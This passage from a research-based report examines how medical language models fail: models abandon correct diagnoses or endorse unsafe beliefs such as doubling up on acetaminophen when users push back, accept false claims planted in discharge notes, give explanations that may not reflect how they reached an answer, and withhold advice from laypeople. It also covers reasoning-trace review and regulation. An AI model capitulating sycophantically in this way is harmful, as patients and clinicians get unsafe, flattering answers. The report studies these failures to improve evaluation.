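| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.2% | 81.3% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 83.3% | 17.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.6% | 38.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.1% | 16.1% | 15.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned more than half of its diagnoses after a user only sounded confused. GPT-5 kept most of its diagnoses but abandoned most of its short answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can defend a diagnosis with further argument, while each objection to a one-word answer pushes the model towards one of the few alternatives.

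They count any change of answer as sycophancy, even when the first answer was wrong. That is broader than Chen and colleagues' definition, and dropping a wrong answer helps the user. It matters more whether a model keeps its right answers more often than its wrong ones. On the research questions, GPT-5 kept its right answers less often, abandoning 88.4% of them compared with 68.4% of its wrong ones.

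GPT-5 first gave 709 right answers and 291 wrong ones. After four objections, it kept about 82 of the right answers and 92 of the wrong ones. A user who trusted only the answers that GPT-5 never changed would have been right 47% of the time, compared with 71% for a user who accepted its first answers. This may be partly because the models often chose "maybe" and kept that answer, which is hard to argue against and often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

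The ranking of the models is less certain than the general pattern. OpenAI's o4-mini, one of the ten models tested, also wrote the objections and judged whether each answer had changed. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, the recorded rate of changed answers was lower for every model, but the order of the three companies stayed the same. Kim and colleagues also ran the Claude models without extended reasoning and cut their replies off at 300 tokens.

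Joy and Farhan (2026), in *MedPRESS*, ran a larger test with somewhat newer models. They wrote 600 conversations in which a patient holds an unsafe belief and defends it over five messages, and had a physician check the safe answer to each. Averaged over 20 model configurations, the models agreed with the unsafe belief in 5.9% of replies to the first message, 58.5% after the patient cited personal experience, and 75.7% by the fifth message. In one conversation about taking two products that both contain acetaminophen, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B gave safe advice three times and then agreed with the patient. This is the dangerous form of the Tylenol confusion, because an acetaminophen overdose can destroy the liver.

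GPT-5.4-Mini did best, with unsafe agreement in 21.9% of its replies and at least once in half of the conversations. Most of the other models were small or open, and Joy and Farhan left out the leading closed models because of cost and access. They also scored strictly, counting a reply as unsafe if it contained warnings but still supported the patient's belief. But strict scoring can't explain the jump from 5.9% to 58.5% after one message, because it applied equally to both.

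These were simulated patients, and doctors hold fewer beliefs of this kind. But doctors do have hunches, and in the Stanford and Microsoft trial, an AI given a physician's three diagnoses often repeated all of them. If a model also changes its answer when a doctor expresses doubt, asking "are you sure?" is a poor substitute for looking up the answer.

### A false line in a discharge note

Sometimes the mistake is in the patient's record rather than in what the user believes. A 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health* measured how often models accept such mistakes. Physicians inserted one made-up recommendation into real hospital discharge notes. One note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to "drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms". Several models accepted this advice, according to *Can Medical AI Lie?*, Mount Sinai's announcement of the study. The researchers also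 used health myths from social media and short invented cases.

A detailed summary of the study, *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, reports 20 models and more than 3.4 million runs, while Mount Sinai's announcement reports nine models and over a million prompts. Models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of cases overall and in close to half of the discharge notes, but were much less likely to accept the social media myths.

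The prompt had asked the models to look for incorrect or fabricated information. A doctor who asks for a summary of a discharge note gives no such warning, so models could accept false claims more often in ordinary use. However, the averages include many small models. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%. According to heise online's *Medical False Statements*, the 20 models tested included GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, all of which have newer successors.

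Wording strongly affected whether models accepted the same false claim. Acceptance fell to about one in eight when the prompt used popular belief as evidence for the claim, and rose when the prompt attributed the claim to an authority. Perhaps "everybody says so" resembles the rumours that models have learned to reject, while a confident clinical sentence resembles the textbooks they learned from.

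Some of this may be ignorance rather than sycophancy, since a small model may not have learned that cold milk is useless for a bleeding oesophagus. The cause hardly matters to a hospital, because errors in patients' records tend to get copied from one note to the next, and a model that repeats an error in a fluent summary makes it look better supported than it is.

### The same patient in a different format

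Rearranging a complete and correct question can also change a model's answer. Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) tested GPT-5 and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-70B, with 355 systematic changes to cancer cases that physicians had checked. The models had to work out the stage of the cancer, meaning how far it has spread, which largely determines the treatment. Changing only the format of the prompt shifted accuracy by over 50%. Models also gave a definite stage when the case didn't contain enough information to determine one.

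The 50% figure comes from a study of three very different models, so a hospital can't use it to predict how much its own model would vary. It is still a reason to doubt any single accuracy figure. If a developer reports that a model stages 90% of cancers correctly, that may hold only with the developer's own template, which a doctor who pastes in a letter or types a few abbreviations isn't using.

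Some of this variation may come from how a model produces its answer rather than how it interprets the patient's case. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied triage questions written in a patient's voice. Earlier tests had found that models often underrated the urgency of such cases when they had to choose from a fixed list, but the same cases scored differently when models could answer freely. The researchers looked inside three small open models and found the same medical features active while the models processed the patient's story. If this holds generally, some models fail triage tests even though they have detected the relevant symptoms, and changing the answer format could recover some of the lost accuracy. A hospital that adds a dropdown list to a product it has already tested may then need to test it again.

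Answers can also depend on who appears to be asking. *IatroBench* (2026) found that the same model gave a schedule for gradually reducing a drug to someone who wrote as a doctor but withheld it from someone who wrote as a patient. When the advice seemed to conflict with safety rules, models supplied the needed action 13.1 percentage points less often to a layperson than to a doctor. A nurse who doesn't mention her job may therefore get the answer a patient would get.

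*KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models diagnosed cases more accurately from a written intake summary or from a conversation in which they could question a simulated patient and order tests. GPT-5.4 diagnosed 12.9 percentage points more cases correctly in conversation, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy fell from 63.9% with the summary to 29.4% in conversation. The two formats didn't provide exactly the same information, so they differed in more than wording. But a hospital that chose DeepSeek-V4-Pro for its score on written cases would greatly overestimate how accurately it diagnoses when it has to question a patient.

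### Models that ask for what is missing

If the doctor leaves out the patient's weight, the model's best response is usually to ask for it. Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) showed in *When and What to Ask* that training can encourage this. They took complete exam questions and removed details that the answer depended on. One original question described a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure, acute chest pain and specific findings on an electrocardiogram. The shortened version mentioned only "a patient" with chest pain and asked for the diagnosis.

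During training, a second model scored each turn. The model being trained lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for asking an irrelevant question. It earned 0.8 for a question about at least one missing detail and 1 for a question that covered them all. On the last turn, it earned 1 point for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong answer and lost 2 for asking another question. The penalties matter because a model that got credit for any question would learn to ask endlessly. Zhao and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy and in how well the model's questions covered the missing details.

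Arslan and colleagues (2026) changed the model's instructions but not the model itself. Their framework, BODHI, described in *An Engineering Framework for Curiosity Driven and Humble AI in Clinical Decision Support*, makes a model assess what it is uncertain about and then applies rules for how to respond. They tested it on 200 difficult health cases. Fang and colleagues instead trained a small open model on 1,235 successful consultations by stronger models and measured how many essential topics it asked the patient about.

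| Method | Model | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BODHI | GPT-4.1-mini | Replies with an appropriate clarifying question | 7.8% | 97.3% |
| BODHI | GPT-4o-mini | Same | 0% | 73.5% |
| Training on good consultations | Qwen3-4B | Essential topics raised | 39.7% | 77.5% |

Asking more questions didn't always make answers much better. With BODHI, the overall quality of GPT-4.1-mini's replies rose by 16.6 percentage points, but GPT-4o-mini's rose by only 2.2, even though it went from never asking questions to asking them in nearly three-quarters of its replies. A model that asks something 97% of the time may also irritate a doctor whose question was complete. The Qwen model's diagnostic accuracy rose from 26% to 39%, which is still too low to be useful on a ward.

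Results for recent models are more encouraging. Fang and colleagues tested 31 models on 333 cases written by clinicians, with another AI playing the patient. GPT-6 Astra raised 88.0% of the essential topics, Claude Opus 5.5 84.4% and Claude Opus 5 89.9%. Both Claude models diagnosed 90.7% of the cases correctly.

No model fully passed more than 29.4% of the cases, but most of the failures weren't due to asking too few questions. To pass, a model also had to order every required test and take every other required action, which Claude Opus 5 did in only 44.1% of cases. Because the task was to interview a patient, the models were expected to ask questions. The results therefore don't show that GPT-6 Astra would stop and ask for a weight when a doctor sends one hurried line about a dose.

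### Whether users should learn to ask better questions

Doctors could learn to use language models as they learn to use other instruments, and some of the remedies can be taught in an afternoon. Adding a single statement that the model may refuse led GPT-4 to decline more than 60% of the requests for misleading letters. A hospital could also teach its staff to include age, weight and kidney function in every dosing question, and to say that they are clinicians.

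That is good advice for gaps the user would recognise. A doctor who knows that the dose depends on weight can learn to include the patient's weight. Training helps much less with a false belief, because the person who holds it has no reason to ask the model to check it. This is a particular risk when clinicians ask about subjects outside their specialty. Instructing models not to be sycophantic is not enough either. When Joy and Farhan tried it, unsafe agreement fell from 58.0% to 43.9% of replies.

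Patients can't be sent on a course in wording questions, and the staff who most need a quick answer have the least time to word theirs well. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) quotes Maximin Lange, one of the researchers behind BODHI, as saying that "the burden should sit on the system to communicate uncertainty visibly". He cautions that his team has tested BODHI only on written cases.

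The supplier can do much of the prompting by writing instructions once and attaching them to every question, or by giving the doctor a form with a box for weight. The user then types an ordinary question and gets a better answer, which is all that zero-shot reliability requires. But Chen and colleagues point out that their reminder about drug names works only because someone foresaw that confusion, and no supplier can foresee all of them. The supplier's instructions also don't reach doctors who use a general chatbot on their own initiative. In *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, one physician describes programming personal tools, mostly with ChatGPT, to get information quickly before making decisions. A few doctors will evidently go to that trouble, but a hospital can't count on the rest to do so at the end of a night shift.

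So training users helps, but the developer still has to show that the product works reliably for people who haven't been trained. For the dosing task, the hospital could write three flawed versions of each test question: one without the patient's weight, one with a wrong creatinine value copied from an old note, and one in which the doctor disputes a correct answer. It would need to keep the complete questions in the test as well, so that a model can't pass by refusing or asking for more information every time. The 300 error-free answers needed to show an error rate below 1% would have to come from the flawed versions alone.

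## What reading the reasoning can reveal that the answer cannot

A model could give 300 correct answers on a hospital's dosing test and still have reached some of them through reasoning that will fail with a later patient. Clinicians can sometimes find such flaws by reading the model's written explanations, but not by checking its answers alone.

*Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* reports 52 defects in models' reasoning across 100 synthetic cases from kidney medicine. Of these, 33 were plain errors of pharmacology, including an invented cross-reaction between sulfonamide drugs and a reversed account of sodium bicarbonate's effects. An invented cross-reaction may make no difference to the patient in the test, who needs a different drug anyway, but it could deprive the next patient of a useful one. The other 19 defects are less worrying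 because the models applied stricter limits for potassium or kidney function than the researchers did, which can be reasonable caution.

### Arthritis patients in Bhubaneswar

Ferdinan and colleagues' example of a model with 95% accuracy and 68% incorrect logic comes from Maharana, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Right Prediction, Wrong Reasoning*. The 2025 study collected records from 160 patients at a hospital in Bhubaneswar, India, and asked six models whether each of 60 of these patients had rheumatoid arthritis. Some setups also gave the model earlier patients' records or had it review its first answer. The best of the 24 combinations of model and setup was 95% accurate, and specialists judged 68% of the reasoning incorrect.

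Both figures are weaker evidence than they seem. About 85% of the patients in the database had rheumatoid arthritis, so a program that gave everyone that diagnosis would have been right about 85% of the time. The specialists rated explanations for only ten patients, so combining the two percentages would not show how many correct diagnoses had incorrect explanations. When given earlier records for those ten patients, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each diagnosed all ten correctly, but the specialists rated only four of each model's explanations as correct.

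The prompts for the diagnosis told the models to write nothing else, and the prompt that Maharana and colleagues used to obtain these explanations already contained the diagnosis. The explanations therefore came after the answers and can't have contributed to them, so they were not reasoning traces.

One case concerned a 45-year-old woman with pain in her right wrist and hand. Gemini cited her pain getting worse with activity and easing with rest as evidence of rheumatoid arthritis, although the prompt described the opposite pattern as typical of the disease. It also cited a previous diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis, but her form mentioned previous pain and swelling, not a diagnosis. Gemini's diagnosis was correct, but the specialists rated its explanation as having a major flaw.

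Suppose the model did diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in anyone with sore hands. It would do well in a clinic where 85% of patients have the disease. In a general practice where one in 20 patients with joint pain has it, the same rule would produce 19 wrong answers for each right one. The clinic's doctors would see only an excellent record, while a specialist who read the explanations might suspect a problem. But testing the model in the general practice would also expose the fault and measure how often it occurred. Maharana and colleagues didn't test the claim that matters most for this argument, that flawed explanations predict later errors.

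The same group repeated the work with newer models, including several trained to reason. *Right Diagnoses For the Wrong Reasons* (Verma, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that three rheumatologists rated explanations for 50 new cases and found 36 correct from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 28 from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and only 6 from QwQ, another reasoning model. The highest diagnostic accuracy was 82%. In the database, 84% of patients had the disease, so if these cases had the same mix, giving everyone that diagnosis would have been at least as accurate. The models' poor explanations therefore came with poor diagnostic performance, which a hospital could have discovered from the answers.

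### First impressions in cancer notes

In a larger study, *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4 to think step by step before answering questions about real notes. They developed a list of error types from 600 responses about breast and pancreatic cancer, then applied it to 822 responses about prostate cancer. Two annotators looked for the first point at which each response departed from clinically valid reasoning.

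GPT-4 made errors in 23.1% of its responses, and 85.4% of these were failures of reasoning rather than of comprehension, such as misunderstanding the question. So about one response in five contained faulty reasoning. The researchers divided the reasoning failures into six types, with these shares in the breast and pancreatic cancer notes:

| Type of error | What it meant in the study | Share of errors |
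|---|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | No check that the information suited the answer | 25.2% |
| Factual error | A step based on a false statement | 21.9% |
| Chart context error | The layout of the note distorted the information | 20.2% |
| Anchoring bias | Too much weight on one piece of information | Under 10% |
| Premature closure | An appropriate answer without enough evidence | Under 10% |
| Stark omission | Relevant information ignored | Under 10% |

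*Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* gives a clear example of anchoring. A patient with known epilepsy collapses, and a heart tracing shows complete heart block, a failure of the heart's electrical signals that can cause fainting. The model answers "seizure" because of the epilepsy. The term "anchoring" comes from research on how doctors think, and it describes the model's text better than it explains why the model produced it. Moëll and colleagues, who used similar labels for DeepSeek-R1's errors, warn that attributing human error mechanisms to a language model is speculative.

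Kenaston and colleagues also had clinicians rate 487 treatment and testing recommendations for prostate cancer without knowing how the annotators had marked the reasoning. Recommendations with reasoning errors scored lower for their likely effect on patients and more often departed from American cancer guidelines. Confirmation bias, anchoring and stark omission were especially common among potentially harmful recommendations.

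In his newsletter AI-Rx, the psychiatrist Bhargav Patel reports that the study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026 and concludes that the safest clinical AI is the one "whose reasoning you can inspect". That doesn't follow from the results, because the study didn't compare models with and without inspectable reasoning. Its main finding was that bad reasoning tended to accompany bad recommendations, which an oncologist who knows the guidelines can reject without reading the reasoning. The annotators also saw each answer along with its reasoning, so a bad answer may have made them more likely to find fault with the steps.

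The study's annotators had a written rubric and no patients waiting. In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that experts needed an average of 3,708 minutes to assess the reasoning on 500 hard medical questions, even with the answers in front of them. That is about seven and a half minutes per question, or most of a GP appointment. These studies show that experts can find faults in written reasoning when that is their job, which is quite different from clinicians finding them during a shift.

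### Readers who are not treating the patient

An evaluation team could do this reading instead of the hospital's busiest staff, using a sample of traces before the hospital adopts a model and again after each update. If a fault appears in 1% of traces, a random sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Reading that sample at seven and a half minutes per trace would take about 37 hours. If clinicians asked 1,000 questions a day and read every trace at the same pace, they would spend about 125 hours a day reading.

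The estimate assumes that the reader recognises the fault. If the reader spots it in only 40% of the traces that contain it, the team needs to read about 750 traces, which takes about 94 hours, to be equally sure of finding one. A hospital group could still manage that, and the evaluators can choose which traces to read. They might take half from wrong answers and half from right ones, to look for faults that don't show up in the test scores.

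A developer can also learn what to fix by reading the reasoning. In a case from *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026), a model took two of a patient's medicines, co-trimoxazole and valaciclovir, as a sign of HIV and diagnosed Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer associated with HIV. It didn't consider that doctors also give both medicines to prevent infections after chemotherapy or a transplant. An evaluator who read this reasoning would know to test the model on other patients who take the same medicines, which the missed diagnosis alone wouldn't suggest.

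An incident investigator can use the trace in a similar way. Suppose the 80-year-old woman in the kidney example receives the full dose of her drug and is harmed. The trace might show that the model left out the factor for women, or that it used her weight from an old note. A dosing calculator would prevent the first error but not the second.

The experiments with planted hints showed that the trace may not reveal what produced the answer, but an investigator can check. If the old weight seems to be the cause, the investigator can correct it, rerun the question several times and see whether the answer changes. A doctor on a ward has no time for that, so doubts about faithfulness are a weaker objection to review by investigators than to review at the bedside.

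A team that reviews a sample of reasoning traces can protect future patients, but not a patient whose doctor is about to act on an answer outside the sample. The team also needs access to the traces, and a hospital that uses GPT or Claude can get at most a summary. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* shows how this lack of access limits outside researchers. GPT-5.1 had the highest anchoring rate of the models tested, at 26.4%. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 6.9%, compared with 22.2% for another DeepSeek model built on the same base. The researchers couldn't say whether R1's training in reasoning caused the difference, partly because they had no access to the models' internal traces.

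The people best placed to read raw traces from the leading American models work for the companies that sell those models. Their reading can still make the products safer, but a hospital that wants independent evidence would need either to get the developer's permission for the hospital's own evaluators to read the traces or to choose a model with an open trace.

### How well software grades reasoning

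Even a large team can read only a small share of a busy hospital's traces, so developers and hospitals might use another language model to screen the rest. Zhou and colleagues tested how closely such a grader agrees with experts. Medical experts wrote out the steps needed to answer each of the 500 questions. The grader, usually GPT-4o-mini, then compared each expert step with the reasoning of the model under test and decided whether that reasoning supported it. The score for one answer was

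$$R = \frac{\text{expert steps that the model's reasoning supports}}{\text{all expert steps}}$$

If the experts list five steps and the model's reasoning covers four, the score is 0.8.

The grader's scores correlated well with the experts' scores, at 0.68 to 0.87 across twelve models, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. The whole job took 52 minutes and cost 80 cents. But the correlation dropped to between 0.01 and 0.27 when the grader had no expert steps to compare with. Without those steps, it gave every model a high average score, between 0.82 and 0.91, while the experts' averages ranged from 0.45 to 0.76.

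The need for reference steps is a serious limitation for a hospital. Experts can write them for a fixed set of test questions, and a developer can then check every new version of a model against them in an hour. But nobody has written them for a question a doctor has just typed, so the lower correlations are the relevant ones for live screening, although a stronger grader than GPT-4o-mini would probably do better.

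Even with reference steps, the grader made mistakes. About 15% of what it passed had not been passed by the experts. In one example, it gave credit for a line of reasoning that the model had considered but later rejected. Raw traces often change direction like this, so they may be harder to grade than tidy explanations.

The model with the highest reasoning score also wasn't the most accurate. The experts scored MedGemma-27B's reasoning highest, at 0.76, but it got only 38.4% of the hard questions right. OpenAI's o3 got 69.2% right despite a lower reasoning score. The score counts how many of the necessary steps appear, and an explanation can include most of them and still end at the wrong option. OpenAI also hides o3's raw trace, so the experts could judge only the explanation in its reply.

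Graders also struggle to identify the type of error they have found. Kenaston and colleagues asked three models to sort GPT-4's responses by type of error. The models were reasonably good at noticing errors, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet put only 26% of the flawed responses in the right category, or 44% when asked about each type separately. The category matters because some types of error were much more common than others in harmful recommendations. The researchers therefore suggest that software screen responses first and experts review the ones it flags.

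Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge*, found even weaker agreement on invented content. Their graders assessed summaries of patients' records, not reasoning traces. Six models summarised the records of 30 patients in Moscow who had had abdominal CT scans. Groups of three radiologists agreed on a rating for each summary. Six models, including one that had written some of the summaries, then rated them.

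Agreement between the graders and the radiologists on whether a summary contained hallucinations ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 on Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 to 1. When the measure compares two sets of ratings, unrelated ratings give about 0.5 on average, so these graders may have done no better than chance. This reading is tentative because ratings of only 0 or 1 produce many ties, which can lower the figure. Agreement was better on relevance, where the best grader reached 0.76.

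Borisov and colleagues graded summaries of patient records using medium-sized open models that a hospital could run on its own computers. The grader passed a summary that described a heavy smoker as abusing alcohol, although his record didn't mention alcohol abuse. In another case, it marked a chest X-ray from April 2025 as missing from the record, although it was there. Borisov and colleagues advise against using such graders to look for hallucinations. Larger models may be more accurate.

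Automatic graders are also weak at detecting missing information, which is one of the main things a reader of traces hopes to find. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues, 2026), a review of automatic graders in health care, describes a study in which five models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, they matched the clinicians' verdict 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on whether it left something out. The first figure is high partly because seriously wrong answers were rare, so a grader that approved everything would also have scored well.

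Human reviewers need a common standard too. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, offer one with seven areas, including factual accuracy, the order of events in a patient's history and safety, and a separate flag for errors that could endanger the patient. A right answer with invalid reasoning scores poorly in the relevant areas. They haven't yet tested whether two clinicians using the rubric would give the same response similar scores.

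### A short reason with a source

Treating clinicians may get more from a short reason they can check than from a long trace. For the woman in the kidney example, the product could show: "Reduced dose. Estimated clearance 28 mL/min, from age 80, weight 60 kg (measured 3 March) and creatinine 1.5 mg/dL (today). The label reduces the dose below 30." Each number could link to its place in the record, and the threshold to the drug's label.

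In about a minute, a doctor could check the patient's weight and its date, put the numbers into a calculator and read the relevant line of the label. That would catch an outdated weight, an invented threshold or a calculation that left out the factor for women. The doctor wouldn't learn that the label also rules out the drug for patients who take another of her medicines, unless they thought to look. They also couldn't establish in a minute whether a cited trial included patients like her, or whether a later trial contradicted it.

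Sources need checking because models often make claims without adequate support. In the 2026 study that Ashoo cites, the evidence supported only 60% to 65% of models' assessments, and GPT-5 and the much older GPT-3.5 both fell within that range. The study reported a hallucination rate of 34% to 37%. If each statement in an answer had a 60% to 65% chance of being supported, independently of the others, a five-statement answer would be fully supported only about 8% to 12% of the time. An unsupported statement can still be true, but the doctor has no quick way to check.

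Ashoo suggests that the model could quote the relevant part of a study so that the doctor doesn't have to search for it, which could save a lot of time. Genovese and colleagues describe a project in which three clinicians checked 13,290 statements from summaries of hospital stays against patients' records. This took 1,618 hours of clinician time, or about seven minutes per statement. That is nearly two and a half minutes per clinician if all three checked every statement. A link to the exact line should make checking much faster, though only a trial could show by how much.

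Software is also better at this kind of checking than at judging a free-standing argument. The same project tested VeriFact, a system that finds passages in the patient's record and uses a language model to judge whether they support each statement. Its verdicts matched the clinicians' final verdict on 92.7% of sentences, while the clinicians agreed with one another between 66.6% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the type of statement. However, VeriFact tended to reject true statements when the doctor who wrote them knew something that wasn't in the record.

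A product could check the model's reasons against the patient's record before the doctor sees the answer, and show only the reasons that pass. The doctor would still have to decide whether they were the right reasons for this patient, because a comparison with the record can't show that.

A doctor can check an answer without a readable trace of the model's reasoning. The model can reason at length out of sight, then give a short reason with links to sources. That reason may not be what produced the answer, but the doctor can still check the weight, the arithmetic and the threshold. Source-linked reasons are therefore as useful to people who argue for zero-shot reliability as to their opponents. The two sides still disagree about whether an answer should be safe for a doctor who doesn't open the links.

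### Reasoning that leaves no text

A reasoning model writes each step as text and then reads that text back in. As it processes a prompt, it also produces internal states, which are long lists of numbers it uses to calculate the probability of each possible next token. A developer could design a model to pass these states, instead of text, from one step to the next and to produce words only for the final answer. The model would still do extra computation before answering, but there would be no written steps to read.

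If reasoning traces were unavailable, a doctor whose product shows only answers would notice no difference. One who now sees a summary would lose it, or would get an explanation written after the answer. People with time to read the traces would lose the most. Kenaston and colleagues' annotators would have had nothing to mark, and Zhou and colleagues' grader would have had nothing to compare with the experts' steps. Developers would also lose a way to monitor their models. When OpenAI released o1, it gave monitoring as one of its reasons for keeping an unedited trace.

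The System 1 models that Yang and colleagues tested already answer without written reasoning. A hospital can measure their accuracy and calibration, and change one detail of a case to see whether the answer changes. Those methods would work just as well on a model that reasoned in its internal states. Such a model could also still give reasons linked to sources, since it can supply them after it has answered.

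Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal states directly, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues did when they looked for medical features in three small models. But this takes specialist tools and access to the model's parameters, which developers don't provide for GPT or Claude. Detecting that certain features are active is also much less informative than reading that a model mistook an infection-preventing drug for a sign of HIV.

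If a model that does not reason in text made half as many errors as one that does, a hospital would have good reason to use it for a well-tested task such as dosing. But the hospital would be less able to discover faults that its tests had not anticipated. If a patient received the wrong dose, the investigator would have only the question, the answer and further experiments on the model to work with.

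## What law and professional rules ask clinicians to review

American and European rules mostly assume that a clinician will decide whether to follow an AI system's recommendation, but they don't require the clinician to read a reasoning trace. Some rules require developers to make review possible, and others hold the clinician responsible for the result whether or not review was possible.

### The basis of a recommendation

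The 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016, takes some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices in the United States, explains how it applies the test in non-binding guidance. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the software has to meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns and signals from sensors.
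2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. Its purpose includes enabling the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

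The fourth condition concerns how the developer designs and describes the product, so software can meet it even if no doctor ever opens the explanation. Failing the condition does not make software illegal, but the software remains a device, and the developer may need FDA's clearance or approval before selling it. A developer can therefore either show professionals the basis of each recommendation or have the software regulated as a device. This is close to the choice between reviewable reasoning and proven answers, though the match is imperfect because FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some lower-risk software.

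FDA uses "basis" to mean more than a chain of reasoning. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the patients the product is for, the information it needs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and point out any that are missing. FDA also advises developers to put the facts that matter most to the decision first, to avoid information overload.

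A reasoning trace would cover only a small part of this. It might show how the software applied its logic to the patient, which FDA says helps professionals, but it would not describe the validation studies. A long trace would also conflict with the advice on overload. The short reason with links to the patient's weight, creatinine and drug label would come much closer to covering it, if the developer also published its test results.

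A validated answer with a confidence figure would probably fail the fourth condition. One of FDA's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and published a summary of its performance. FDA would still regulate it as a device, partly because the professional can't tell which information the program used or which variables most influenced the recommendation. The developer could sell such a program, but would have to meet FDA's requirements for devices.

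A model that gives one specific treatment instruction fails the third condition, because FDA considers such an instruction to be more than support for a decision. Since January 2026, however, FDA has said that it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. National Law Review points out that FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether there is only one such option.

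### Decisions too urgent to review

FDA issued the current guidance on 29 January 2026. It replaced a version from 6 January, which had replaced the September 2022 guidance. FDA's commissioner presented the January revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation, but the law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that it was not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

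Under the 2022 version, software for time-critical decisions failed the third condition. On 6 January FDA removed most of that language and put urgency under the fourth condition instead. It deleted at least one leftover reference on 29 January. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions still doesn't qualify for the exemption, but the stated reason is now that a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the recommendation.

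FDA accepts that clinicians cannot be expected to do the review when a decision is urgent. It says automation bias can cause people to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because no prompt appeared. It adds that the bias increases when action is urgent, citing a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M.L. Cummings.

Evidence from clinicians suggests that urgency is too narrow a test. Errors in the advice misled the physicians in Qazi's trial even though no patient was waiting. The FDA assumes that professionals with enough time and training can review the basis of a recommendation. It says developers may sometimes need usability tests to find out whether their product makes this possible, but it doesn't require a trial showing that professionals catch errors.

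### A reason of the doctor's own

State medical boards license doctors in the United States and can discipline them. In April 2024, their national federation, the FSMB, adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which states that the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and "should be held accountable for any harms that occur". JD Supra notes that the policy is nonbinding, but it advises the boards that regulate doctors.

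The federation expects a doctor who follows an AI recommendation to be able to give a rationale. Following it without one may fall below the standard of care, even if the patient does well. This expectation conflicts with acting on an answer as given, even if the model is almost never wrong. A doctor who departs from the recommendation should write down the reason and be ready to defend it if the patient comes to harm. Under the policy, doctors should keep some record of how they used the result in either case, but only those who disagree have to record a reason, which could make agreeing easier on a busy shift.

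The federation accepts that some algorithms are too complex for people to understand, and it doesn't want boards to prohibit them. A doctor who can't explain such a system step by step should still offer "a reasonable interpretation of how the AI arrived at a particular output" and explain why following or ignoring that output met the standard of care.

A trace would help the doctor with the first of these tasks, but it could also mislead, because it may give only medical arguments for an answer the model took from a hint. A doctor who repeated those arguments to a board would be giving a reasonable but wrong interpretation. A validated answer with a confidence figure gives the doctor a good reason to believe the answer, but little idea of how the system reached it.

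The second task doesn't depend on the model's reasoning. "Her clearance is 28, and the label gives a lower dose for clearance below 30" is a rationale in the doctor's own terms, and doctors justify acting on a laboratory analyser's result in the same way. Most of what the federation requires is medical judgement of this kind, which a doctor can exercise without reading the model's reasoning.

The policy recommends that hospitals and others who choose AI tools train physicians to use them, give physicians access to performance reports and regularly review how well the tools work. It also recommends tools that boards can audit when they investigate whether a doctor's reliance was reasonable. An audit would be difficult if the model's developer withheld the reasoning trace, although a board could still examine the inputs, the answer and the test results.

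### European duties and their new dates

The EU's AI Act places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, two groups of which matter most in hospitals. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, including medical devices, if an outside body must assess the product. Annex III lists particular uses, including emergency patient triage.

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which became law in July, postponed the high-risk duties. EU lawmakers gave delays in technical standards and in setting up national assessment bodies as reasons. The present dates are:

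| System | Transparency and oversight duties apply from | Right to an explanation under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage system under Annex III | 2 December 2027 | Yes, from 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk medical device under Annex I | 2 August 2028 | No |

The duties will apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A hospital could therefore keep using an older dosing tool for years without the new protections, though medical devices must still meet the EU's separate device rules in the meantime. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device rules the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026), so the duties could change again.

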